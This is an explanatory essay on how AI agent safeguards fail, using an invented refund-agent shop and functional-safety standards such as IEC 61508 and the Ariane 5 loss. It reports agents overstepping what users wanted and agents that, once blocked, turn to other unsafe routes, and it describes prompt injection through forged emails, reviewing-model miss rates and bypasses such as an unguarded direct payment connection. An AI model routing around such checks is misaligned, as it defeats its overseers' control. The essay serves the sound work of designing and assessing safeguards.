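# Systematic and random failure in the safeguards of AI agents

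## Agent safeguards and the basic vocabulary of failure

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as an email account, a payment service or a command line. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and run office processes with little human involvement. Because an agent acts, its errors can directly cost money, destroy data or disclose private information. Developers therefore add safeguards, technical measures that stop, limit or report harmful actions. Some safeguards are AI models that judge what the agent is about to do. Others are ordinary code that follows written rules. Developers often call these deterministic, meaning that they give the same output whenever the input and the internal state are the same. How much we can conclude about safety from that property is a question for functional safety, the engineering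 of protective systems such as emergency shutdowns.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the components of an agent as a model, a set of tools and written instructions. The model receives the task and requests a tool with specific inputs, ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model makes its next request. This loop repeats until the task ends or a limit stops the run. The definition excludes simple chatbots. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a similar definition in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, their catalogue of 30 prominent agents. A system had to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through several steps, change its surroundings and handle vague instructions. In practice, they looked for at least three tool calls without step-by-step guidance and for write access to a computer.

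The model's request is only text until other software acts on it. Most safeguards work between the request and its effect.

### A refund agent

The running example is an invented online shop with a customer-service agent that reads email and issues refunds. A rule blocks any single refund over $500. An allowlist, which is a list of permitted items that blocks everything else, limits the domains the agent can email. A reviewing model, separate from the agent's own, checks every action that passes the rules. In the shop's tests, it missed 5% of the harmful actions.

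The shop and its numbers are made up, but the design is ordinary. OpenAI's guide uses a refund agent as an example and lists large refunds among the actions that should wait for a person. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the documentation for Amazon's agent platform, uses a refund tool with a $500 limit to explain how the platform's rules work.

### One refund through the stack

Suppose a customer writes that a $450 jacket arrived torn. The agent's model produces a request to the refund tool, with an order number, the amount and an address for the receipt.

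The permission check comes first. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes how this works on Amazon's platform. The check sits outside the agent's code, in a gateway that intercepts each request to a tool and evaluates it against written policies, which specify who may use which tool and under what conditions. The gateway denies a request if any matching policy forbids it, and otherwise allows it if a matching policy permits it. If no policy matches, the gateway denies the request, so the agent can't use a tool that no policy covers. The jacket refund is under the limit and passes.

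*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes a version of this check in which a policy engine can ask the user for confirmation, as well as allow or block an action. In one example, it blocks purchases over $500 and asks for confirmation between $100 and $500. The rules can also depend on earlier events. One rule stops the agent from emailing outsiders without the user's approval just after it has processed data from a suspicious source.

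The allowlist check is simpler. Code looks up the domain in the receipt's address and refuses the request if the domain isn't on the list.

A sandbox limits what the agent's tools can reach while they run. If the agent writes a short script to work out a partial refund, the sandbox confines that script to its own files and cuts it off from the network. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) groups sandboxing with dry runs, staged execution and compensating actions, all of which keep an action harmless or reversible for as long as possible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the company's coding agent, notes that each new capability needs its own sandbox configuration and that any tool needing the network breaks the isolation.

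The request then reaches the reviewing model. The one in Claude Code receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot sway the verdict, and the results of earlier tool calls because they can contain hostile instructions. The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, and only the actions it flags go through a slower second pass with written reasoning. The second pass cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary traffic, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases. Tuning a reviewing model always involves some trade-off between these two kinds of error, and the developer has to choose how much of each to accept.

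A human approval step pauses an action until a person approves or rejects it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works in the company's developer kit. The software records an interruption instead of running the tool, saves the state of the run, and resumes from the same point after the decision. At the shop, a member of staff decides whether to approve whatever the reviewing model flags.

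How well the pause protects anyone depends on how much attention the person pays. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while the reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product, so the gap between people and the model may be narrower in ordinary use. Still, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but a rate that high suggests that users rarely read them carefully.

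The log comes last and doesn't prevent any action. Díaz and colleagues say it should record the inputs, the tools and parameters, the outputs and ideally the intermediate reasoning. An entry for the jacket refund lets the shop find a wrong payment the next morning and perhaps reverse it, so a measure that only reports what happened still counts as a safeguard.

Many products lack some of these layers, or at least their developers do not document them. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing for 9 of their 30 agents and no documented guardrails for 9. The order of the layers also varies, and it affects which actions are reviewed. In Claude Code, the rules that allow an action apply before the reviewing model, so an allowlisted action never reaches the model. Anthropic therefore sets aside any user-written rule broad enough to let arbitrary code skip the review. The shop is stricter,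 because an action must pass the rules and then the reviewing model as well.

### Faults, failures and demands

A rule-based safeguard uses ordinary code to make decisions from written rules, as with the $500 limit. A model-based safeguard uses an AI model to judge an input, a plan or an action, as the shop's reviewing model does. The type depends on how the safeguard decides each request. For example, AWS lets customers write policies in plain language and automatically converts them into its policy language, Cedar, but the resulting check is rule-based because ordinary code applies the finished policy.

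A mixed stack combines both kinds of safeguard, sometimes with human approval, to protect against the same harms. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) sorted 21 proposed permission systems in much the same way, separating automatic checks without AI, AI guardrails, and user decisions. Google's engineers recommend using both kinds because they consider neither sufficient alone, since written rules lack context and novel attacks can still fool models.

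A fault is a defect in a system, and a failure is an event in which the system does not do what it is required to do. AWS's refund example contains a fault. The stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule printed beneath it permits only amounts under $500. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault "dormant" when it is not currently causing an error. This fault would stay dormant while customers requested refunds under $500, and would cause a failure when somebody requested exactly $500 and the tool refused. That failure would only annoy a customer, but a mistake in the other direction would pay out money that the shop meant to keep.

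Comparing the code with its written requirement will not find every fault. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a service can also fail because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work behind a formal check into three stages: specification, in which someone turns a requirement into a formal rule; verification, in which software determines whether the agent's plan satisfies the rule; and enforcement, in which some mechanism intervenes if it does not. The paper describes every stage as fragile.

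A demand is an occasion when the safeguard needs to work, which for an agent means an attempted harmful action. If a forged email leads the agent to propose a $450 refund for an order that nobody placed, that is a demand. The refund for the torn jacket is not, because it is legitimate and the safeguard should let it through.

One task can produce several demands, because a blocked agent often tries something else, so the number of demands can be larger than the number of tasks that went wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code encourages further attempts by returning each refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path. Control passes to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. A survey by Dantas and colleagues describes one study of agents that carry out transactions, in which the safeguard stopped 94% of the unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still finished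 fewer than one task in twenty both correctly and without a violation, because they turned to other unsafe routes. The survey calls for replication of this result.

### Probability of failure on demand

Engineers measure a protective system by its probability of failure on demand, or pfd. ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018), a glossary from a maker of industrial equipment, defines the average pfd as the probability that a device "will be in a failed state" when a demand arrives. That wording suits a valve, which either works today or does not. A reviewing model can catch one forged email and miss the next without anything in it having broken, so for agents a slightly different wording fits better: the pfd is the chance that a safeguard fails on a demand drawn from a stated range of conditions. In symbols,

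pfd = P(the safeguard fails | a demand from the stated range occurs).

The shop's reviewing model missed 5% of harmful actions in tests, so its estimated pfd is 0.05 for harmful actions like those in the tests. The pfd is a share of demands, which here are the harmful actions, and not of all the agent's actions. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and 20 are harmful, the expected number of misses is one, provided the 20 resemble the test cases.

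That proviso matters a great deal. The invented 5% is close to a real figure, since Claude Code's reviewing model missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. On the 52 real cases, in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the same pipeline missed 17%, or about nine. That is about three times the synthetic rate, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number", though with so few cases it is a rough estimate. Neither figure is the reviewing model's pfd in general, because a pfd is defined only for a specified set of demands.

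An assurance claim is a statement about a system's safety, together with its conditions and the evidence for it. For the shop, one claim would be that the reviewing model misses about 5% of harmful refunds and emails of the kinds in the test set, based on those tests. Claims can differ in kind as well as in strength. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a protective system with two components. Engineers presume that one contains faults, so it supports only a claim of reliability, meaning that it fails rarely. The other is so simple and so extensively analyzed that a claim of "perfection" is plausible.

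### The rule that always gives the same answer

The shop now has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for its reviewing model but not for its $500 rule. If the agent requests a $501 refund a thousand times under the same settings, a correctly working rule refuses it every time. That consistency isn't enough to justify a pfd of zero, which would mean that the rule never fails. Such a claim needs its own evidence, which is scarce. Eleven of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed ground their policies in formal methods, yet none comes with a proof that the code enforcing those policies is correct.

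Functional safety begins by sorting failures by cause. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has physically degraded. A systematic failure has a definite cause in design, specification, settings or procedure. Once certain conditions hold, it occurs "with a probability equal to 1", according to an international standard quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry.

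## How functional safety separates systematic from random failure

The central standard of functional safety is IEC 61508, published in seven parts by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Makers of shutdown valves, railway signals and machine controls follow it or a version adapted to their industry. It deals mainly with harm to people and the environment, and an online shop is not required to apply it. Still, its account of how protective systems fail fits the shop's safeguards well, and it defines "random" and "systematic" precisely.

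### The two definitions

Ladkin (2018) quotes both definitions from the 2010 edition in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Random hardware failures are those "occurring at a random time" through "degradation mechanisms in the hardware", such as a spring corroding or a capacitor drying out. Equipment contains many components that degrade at different speeds, so engineers can predict how often such failures will occur across a large population, but not when a particular one will occur.

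A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it. According to the notes to the definition, a repair without such a change usually leaves the cause in place, and engineers can produce the failure on purpose by simulating its cause. The listed causes include human error in writing the safety requirements and in designing and implementing software.

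Agent developers recommend certain safeguards because they are deterministic, and the standard uses the same word to define systematic failure. Suppose an employee sets the shop's refund limit to $5,000 instead of $500. The rule is still deterministic, but it now approves a $4,000 refund every time the agent requests one. Restarting or replacing the server won't help, because the cause is the wrong number.

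The standard treats a mistyped limit as a software fault, even if it was a clerical slip. Part 4, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines software as an intellectual creation that includes "programs, procedures, data, rules and any associated documentation". Configuration data counts as part of the application software. The $500 limit and every entry on the email allowlist are therefore software, and failures caused by errors in them are systematic. The underlying server can still break at random, but if the gateway is designed to refuse all requests while the server is down, a breakdown only delays refunds.

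IEC 61508 uses "random" in a narrower sense than probability theory does. Ladkin writes, "It means that your kit breaks." Another note places every failure of a safety-related system in one of the two categories, so any failure that doesn't come from hardware degradation is systematic, however unpredictable it looks. Nobody can tell in advance which forged email will get past the shop's reviewing model, yet each miss is a systematic failure under the standard.

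### How engineers count hardware failures

For random hardware failures, engineers calculate a number and compare it with a target. A risk analysis first establishes how reliable a safety function has to be, and the standard expresses the answer as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of university lecture slides, give the targets for each level:

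| Level | Average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

PFDavg applies to functions that must act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly rate applies to functions that act more often or all the time. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, a SIL 2 function must fail less than once in 100 demands or, if it is used frequently, less than once in 100 years.

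A simple case shows where the number comes from. Suppose a shutdown valve develops hidden failures at a rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and engineers test it once a year, so that the interval τ between tests is 8,760 hours. If the valve breaks, nobody notices until the next test. The chance that it is broken t hours after a test is about λt, and averaging this over the whole interval gives

PFDavg ≈ λτ/2 = (2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760)/2 ≈ 0.009,

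which is within the SIL 2 range. Now add an identical second valve to the same pipe, so that either valve can stop the flow. Protection fails only if both are broken at once. The chance of that is about (λt)², which averages to (λτ)²/3, or roughly 0.0001. One extra valve has made the system more than eighty times as reliable.

The improvement depends on the valves failing independently, and engineers correct for shared causes with a term called the beta factor. *Rationale*, from the chipmaker Microchip's guide to safety design, lists independence among the usual modeling assumptions, along with constant failure rates and perfect tests. These assumptions are reasonable for well-maintained hardware, but they have no obvious counterpart for a refund rule, which does not wear out between tests.

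The targets in the table relate to random hardware failures, so they do not cover the misses of the shop's reviewing model. The model's pfd of 0.05 is inside the SIL 1 range, but the pfd column is for demands that arrive no more than once a year. With 20 harmful actions a month, the shop would have to use the hourly rate instead. One expected miss a month is about 1.4 × 10⁻³ failures per hour, more than a hundred times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows.

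### How the standard treats systematic faults

According to an IEC note that Ladkin quotes, the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified because the events leading to them are hard to predict. The standard therefore regulates how people develop a system instead of setting a numerical target for its systematic faults.

Engineers use the safety integrity level (SIL) that the safety function needs to look up techniques for each phase of the work. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 2 has separate tables for mistakes in specification, design, integration, validation, and operation and maintenance, and others for controlling the effects of faults that remain. For software, Lundteigen and Rausand list techniques such as formal methods for writing the specification, programming languages with restricted features, and static analysis, which examines code without running it. A component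 developed with the techniques for a given level receives a systematic capability (SC) from 1 to 4. An SC 3 component may be used in a SIL 3 function, but an SC 2 component normally may not.

A systematic capability is a grade for development work, not a measured failure rate. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, writes that the standard "deliberately" leaves out probabilities for systematic failure and that a developer can claim a higher capability by using more of the listed techniques. Ladkin considers the general idea sound, because code written in a language designed for verification and translated with checked tools deserves more trust than code from an unsupervised contractor, but criticizes the process as "check-boxy" because a team records whether it used formal methods, but not how or why.

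Once a team has met the requirements, the standard lets it claim that the safety function achieves its numerical target. A SIL 2 rating can therefore give the false impression that the safety function's failure rate has been measured. Engineers have calculated that the hardware will fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, but nobody has to show the same for the software. The claim about the software relies on a judgment that careful development leaves few dangerous faults. That judgment draws on long experience with industrial control systems, which may not carry over to agent safeguards.

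Under the standard, even a team using the best methods may not claim a PFDavg below 10⁻⁵ or an hourly failure rate below 10⁻⁹ for a single safety-related system. According to a note in the standard, these limits reflect what the committee thought achievable for relatively complex systems, and simple systems might do better. The shop's $500 rule is a single comparison, but it depends on a gateway, a policy language and a configuration process, so it would be hard to defend as a simple system.

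The standard gives some credit for using two components. If two elements each have a systematic capability (SC) of N and are sufficiently independent, their combination can count as at most SC N + 1. Microchip adds that engineers may use this step only once for an element, so they can't repeatedly combine weak components to reach SC 4. To establish independence, engineers have to consider whether the elements use different approaches and technologies, and whether they share parts, services such as a power supply, or procedures for operation, maintenance and testing.

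The N + 1 rule gives much less credit than multiplying the failure probabilities would. If two independent systems each failed on 1 demand in 1,000, both would fail together on 1 in a million, which is better than the table's best level. Under the rule, two SC 3 elements reach only SC 4. This caution makes sense because two development teams can misunderstand the same requirement in the same way. The shop gets no credit under the rule, because neither its refund rule nor its reviewing model has a systematic capability.

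### Disputes over the boundary

Other standards word the distinction differently. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, describes a systematic failure as one that comes from an existing fault and occurs consistently under particular conditions. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, quotes similar wording from ISO 12489, a standard for reliability calculations, which describes a failure that "consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use". The IEC's own vocabulary also differs from IEC 61508. Ladkin, who worked for a time on the vocabulary's committee, attributes this partly to the two committees having almost no members in common.

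ISO 12489 and IEC 61508 can classify the same AI model failure differently. Suppose the shop's reviewing model catches a forged email on one attempt and misses an identical one on the next, because the software that produces its answers includes an element of chance. The miss doesn't fit ISO 12489's definition of a systematic failure because it isn't consistent. It fits that standard's definition of a random failure quite well, since the definition covers failures that depend on demands and whose probability engineers may be able to predict. Under IEC 61508, the miss is systematic because no hardware degraded. By contrast, a mistyped refund limit is systematic under all of these definitions.

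The boundary is unclear even for hardware. Morgan (2018), replying to Ladkin on the mailing list, points out that radiation can randomly flip a bit in a computer's memory without degrading anything, so the definition of random hardware failure seems incomplete. Morgan also asks how documentation could eliminate a systematic failure. An example from the Analog Devices post suggests an answer. If a chip burns out because a customer ran it above its rated voltage, the cause might be a data sheet that did not make the limit clear, and a clearer one would prevent the next failure.

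Analog Devices also asks whether any failure is truly random. When engineers examine a chip that failed in service, they often find that a wider track or denser metal at one spot would have prevented the failure, which looks like a design fault. By that reasoning, almost no failures would count as random, since a different design might have prevented almost any breakdown. The company concludes that the question may be academic, because IEC 61508 has measures for both types. That is a fair answer for chip designers, who have to apply both sets of measures anyway. The classification matters more to anyone who calculates failure rates, because it determines which failures they count.

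According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a white paper from the functional safety company exida, the standards committee left systematic failures out of the calculation because it assumed that a change in design or procedure would remove each one completely and permanently. exida objects that fixes don't always work. It also reports that some companies classify most of their equipment failures as systematic, so the calculated rate makes the protection look better than it is. exida would count every failure and use later data to check whether a fix had worked, although engineers disagree about whether systematic failures can be given a meaningful rate.

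The committee's assumption is even weaker for agent safeguards. Correcting the mistyped limit removes that failure, but developers often add tools, permissions and rules to agents, and each change can introduce a new fault. A successful fix is therefore poor evidence that the next version will be free of faults.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows what can happen when engineers prepare for random failures but a systematic one occurs. On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after main engine ignition, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket had two, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch over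 if the active unit failed. This protects against hardware breakdowns in the same way as the second valve in the pipe.

The software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. Its alignment function kept running for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode so that engineers on earlier models could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need this feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

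During the flight, the alignment function tried to convert a value called the horizontal bias from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one. The value was too large for the smaller format because Ariane 5 had a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4 (Ladkin, 1998). Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this type of error and protected the conversions of four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin made an overflow unlikely. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

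The rocket could have survived the overflow if the specification had not required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception. Shutting down is sensible when a part breaks and a healthy backup can take over, but this backup was running the same software during the same flight. It stopped first, and the active unit followed about one data cycle later, according to BTW Media. The rocket lost its guidance because what the board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment" had shut down.

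The board criticized a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure" throughout the program. Engineers had assumed software was correct until shown to be at fault. The board recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best accepted methods demonstrate that it is correct. It also concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would have exposed the problem, but the project had replaced the real units with software models in its full flight simulations. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure in simulation, as expected for a systematic failure.

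Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disputed the board's diagnosis and argued that the real causes were mistakes in capturing the requirements for the whole rocket and its environment, and in designing the onboard computer system, rather than errors in specifying or designing the software. The disagreement affects which engineers should have caught the problem, but the failure is systematic on either account, and a second identical unit could not have prevented it.

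The shop could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Running its refund rule on two servers protects it when one breaks, but if an employee enters the wrong limit, both servers approve the same bad refund.

### Harm without a fault

A system can also harm people when every component works as designed. For example, a car's camera and software may match their design and still fail to recognize a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, addresses this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions and is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508.

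ISO 21448 attributes such harm to two kinds of insufficiency. A specification can fail to cover some situation, or a component can perform inadequately because its technology isn't good enough for the situation it meets. Engineers look for the conditions that expose these weaknesses, including foreseeable misuse by drivers. They then try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and undiscovered.

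Both kinds occur at the shop. A customer might receive two $450 refunds for one $450 jacket, because the rule limits each refund but not the total for an order. The rule works as written, but its specification is insufficient. IEC 61508 can cover this case too, since it lists errors in the safety requirements among the causes of systematic failure.

IEC 61508 is harder to apply to the reviewing model, whose 5% miss rate is a case of insufficient performance. The standard classes the misses as systematic by default, and its remedy for systematic failures is to find the cause and remove it. But the shop may find no single defect behind the misses, only imperfect judgment. Retraining or replacing the model might reduce the misses but probably wouldn't eliminate them. ISO 21448 describes the model better in this respect because it treats limited performance as a hazard in its own right.

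### Where the standards place AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, distinguishes three ways to combine AI with functional safety. An AI system, such as the shop's reviewing model, can carry out a safety function. A safety function without AI, such as the $500 rule, can protect equipment that AI controls. Developers can also use AI to design a safety function, for instance by having a model draft the refund rules. The shop could do all three at once, and each would need different evidence.

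TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well existing methods can support a safety claim. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards can be sufficient only when combined with additional methods. For class III, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods.

The car industry has its own document, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as PAS 8800. It covers unsafe behavior caused by insufficient outputs of an AI component, by systematic errors and by random hardware errors. This combination of the concern of ISO 21448 with the two categories of IEC 61508 seems the most natural scheme for a model-based safeguard.

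A language model that reviews refunds is unlikely to qualify as class I. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, explains that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system operates deterministically and is safe in all its functions. AI methods differ so much from those the standards recommend that developers need alternative arguments. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's nuclear regulator, notes that current AI applications also generally lack a specification of their expected behavior. The shop can check its refund rule against a written requirement, but it has no comparable list of every email that the reviewing model should block.

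The next edition of IEC 61508 will address AI directly. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 applies on its own to class I AI technology, and together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II. It has no such provision for class III software, although engineers could still assign an integrity level to the hardware that runs it. The draft keeps the statement that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified.

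The new edition is close to publication. IEC's 2026 entry for Part 1 and its entry for Part 3, the software part, both show that voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026 and still list the edition as in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date on its *Standards Development* page, so the 2010 edition remains in force. The new Part 3 extends its requirements for reused software to SC 3 and SC 4, which is relevant to the kind of mistake that destroyed the Ariane rocket.

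TS 22440 is further behind. The German standards body DIN still describes Part 1 as a project in its entry, *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC's entry for Part 3, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, shows a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026. Part 3 will contain worked examples. If IEC 61508 appears first, it will refer developers of class II safeguards to requirements not yet published in final form.

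## What calling a safeguard "deterministic" does and does not claim

With the new standards for AI still unfinished, agent developers describe their safeguards largely in their own words, and "deterministic" is a popular one. Its strict meaning covers only repeatable output, but in product announcements and security guides it often suggests more. Someone who hears that the shop's $500 rule is deterministic might take it to mean any of the following:

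- Repeatability: the same request, in the same state, gets the same answer.
- Interception: every refund passes through the check.
- Correct code: the code computes the rule as somebody wrote it down.
- Intended settings: the limits and modes in force are the ones the shop meant to use.
- Prevention: the rule stops the harm that the shop is worried about.

Only repeatability follows from the strict meaning. The shop's rule can be perfectly repeatable while any of the other claims is false.

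### Five claims about one refund rule

InfoQ (2026) describes Cedar, AWS's policy language, as repeatable, meaning that the same request gets the same answer regardless of what happened before it or the order in which the policies ran. Auditors can therefore rerun a logged request to see why the gateway allowed it.

The internal state starts to matter once a rule depends on what the agent has already done. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes newer rules of this kind, such as one that keeps a running total under a threshold. Under that rule, a $450 refund might pass and an identical request ten minutes later might fail. The rule is still deterministic, because the recorded history is part of its state and changed between the two requests.

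Whether a safeguard intercepts every action depends on how the developers connected the agent to its tools. Suppose the shop's first version of the agent had a direct connection to the payment provider, and the developers later added the gateway but forgot to remove the old connection. The gateway refuses a $501 refund every time, yet the agent can pay out any amount through the old connection. Tests of the rule would not reveal this, because the rule works whenever it runs. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for a system in which every request has to pass through the check.

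Code can also make the same mistake every time. AWS's refund rule, which wrongly refuses exactly $500, errs on the safe side. The shop's code would err the other way if it compared amounts as text instead of numbers. As text, 1000 comes before 500 because 1 comes before 5, so the code would approve every $1,000 refund. Tests at $499 and $501 would still give the right answers, because numbers with the same number of digits sort in the same order either way.

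The settings can be wrong even if nobody mistypes a number. AWS's policy engine has a log-only mode for testing rules, in which it evaluates each request and records the result but doesn't enforce it. In one of AWS's development toolkits, this mode is the default when a developer attaches an engine to a gateway. Individual policies have a similar switch, but they default to enforcement. A developer at the shop could therefore see that the refund rule is active and overlook that the engine as a whole is only logging. The engine would correctly record a $4,000 refund as denied, but the refund would still go through.

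Prevention can fail even if all the other claims are true. A $450 refund for an order that nobody placed is under the limit, so the rule permits it. More rules can narrow such gaps without closing them. The shop could use a temporal policy to cap the total refunded for each order, which would stop a customer from getting two refunds for one jacket in the same conversation. But these policies use only the history of one session. If the shop starts a new session for each email, the total resets each time, so a customer who writes twice can get both refunds.

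### Repeatability without rules, and rules without repeatability

A safeguard can be safe without being deterministic. Suppose the shop keeps its $500 limit and also sends one in twenty smaller refunds, chosen at random, to a member of staff for approval. The combined check is no longer deterministic, since the same $450 request may go through today and wait for approval tomorrow. But it still stops every refund that the limit alone would stop, and sometimes stops others.

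Repeatability also doesn't distinguish rules from AI models. A language model's answers usually vary because the software running it picks each word partly by chance, and developers can remove most or all of that chance. If the shop removed enough of it that its reviewing model always gave the same email the same verdict, the model would be deterministic. It would still miss about 5% of harmful actions like those in the tests, and any forged email that got past it once would always get past it.

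When developers contrast deterministic safeguards with AI models, the important difference is usually that a person wrote the safeguard's rule, other people can read it, and ordinary code applies it. "Rule-based" describes this difference more accurately than "deterministic".

### How Google, AWS and Microsoft use the word

In their paper on Google's agents, Díaz and colleagues write that deterministic enforcement provides "reliable and predictable hard limits". They add that developers can test and audit it, and that it limits the worst a malfunctioning agent can do. "Predictable" mostly means repeatable. "Hard limits" also implies that the safeguard intercepts the agent's actions, that its code is correct and that its settings are as intended, since a limit isn't hard if the agent can go around it or an employee has set it wrongly.

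The statement about the worst case concerns prevention, and the Google engineers qualify it in the next paragraph. They warn that comprehensive policies are hard to write for agents with many possible actions, and that a rule may allow a harmful action in situations its writers did not anticipate. Their example is an agent that emails someone after reading a document. The email may be a summary the user asked for or a leak of confidential data, and a simple rule cannot reliably distinguish the two.

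Their comparison with AI models is less careful. They write that model-based defenses cannot provide absolute guarantees, so where a situation demands absolute safety, these defenses are inadequate on their own and developers must combine them with deterministic controls. By the engineers' own account, deterministic controls can't provide that guarantee either, because a rule may be wrong for the situation, but a reader could easily conclude from the comparison that they do.

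AWS makes a stronger promise in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the main documentation page for the gateway's rules, which lists "Deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees" among the product's benefits. The explanation beneath covers repeatability and interception, meaning that the gateway evaluates every action that goes through it, regardless of how the customer built the agent.

The condition "that goes through it" is easy to miss, but it excludes the shop's forgotten connection to the payment provider. A feature list further down the same page omits the condition and refers to "all agent requests". That is true only if the agent has no other route, which the customer has to ensure.

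The AWS software that converts plain-language policies also uses automated reasoning to find policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. This could catch a rule that lets anyone refund any amount. It has no obvious way to catch a $5,000 limit that an employee meant to be $500, because each is a sensible limit for some shop.

AWS is much less explicit than Google about prevention. AWS's *Limitations* lists technical restrictions, such as a maximum of four decimal places for numbers and 10 KB for a policy, but doesn't warn that a correctly enforced rule may permit a harmful action. AWS acknowledges the problem indirectly through its temporal policies. As InfoQ explains, Cedar alone can restrict single actions but cannot describe a sequence of them, and many constraints developers want concern sequences, such as getting approval before acting. AWS's newer rules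 can also use a score from an AI model as an input, in which case the decision is only as repeatable as the score.

Microsoft defines a deterministic defense in a 2025 account of how it protects its products against indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system mistakes them for instructions from its user. A probabilistic defense makes such attacks less likely to work but may miss some. A deterministic defense "can guarantee that a particular attack will not succeed", even when the product contains a language model.

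Microsoft's definition therefore includes prevention, which also depends on everything else working. Prevention is a much stronger claim than repeatability, but it covers only one attack at a time. In Microsoft's example, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way for data to leak from one of the company's products. Microsoft deterministically blocked that route, looked for variants and blocked some similar routes. The guarantee for the original route came only after someone had found it, and undiscovered routes have no such guarantee. Microsoft's summary is accurate on this point, since it refers to blocking "known" methods.

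Microsoft also states that deterministic defenses may not be possible in every case. For instance, reliably detecting injected instructions is an open research problem. When the company cannot detect or block a harmful effect well enough, it asks the user to approve the action.

In its definition, Microsoft attributes the misses of probabilistic defenses to randomness, such as chance in a language model's choice of words. That can't be the whole explanation, since the shop's reviewing model would still miss forged emails if its developers removed the randomness.

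### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting meant to stop prompt injection from leaking a user's data. It restricts the routes by which data could leave and doesn't try to recognize the injected instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it in February as a setting for a small number of people in organizations, such as executives and security teams, who face advanced threats. In June, the company began offering it to people with personal accounts.

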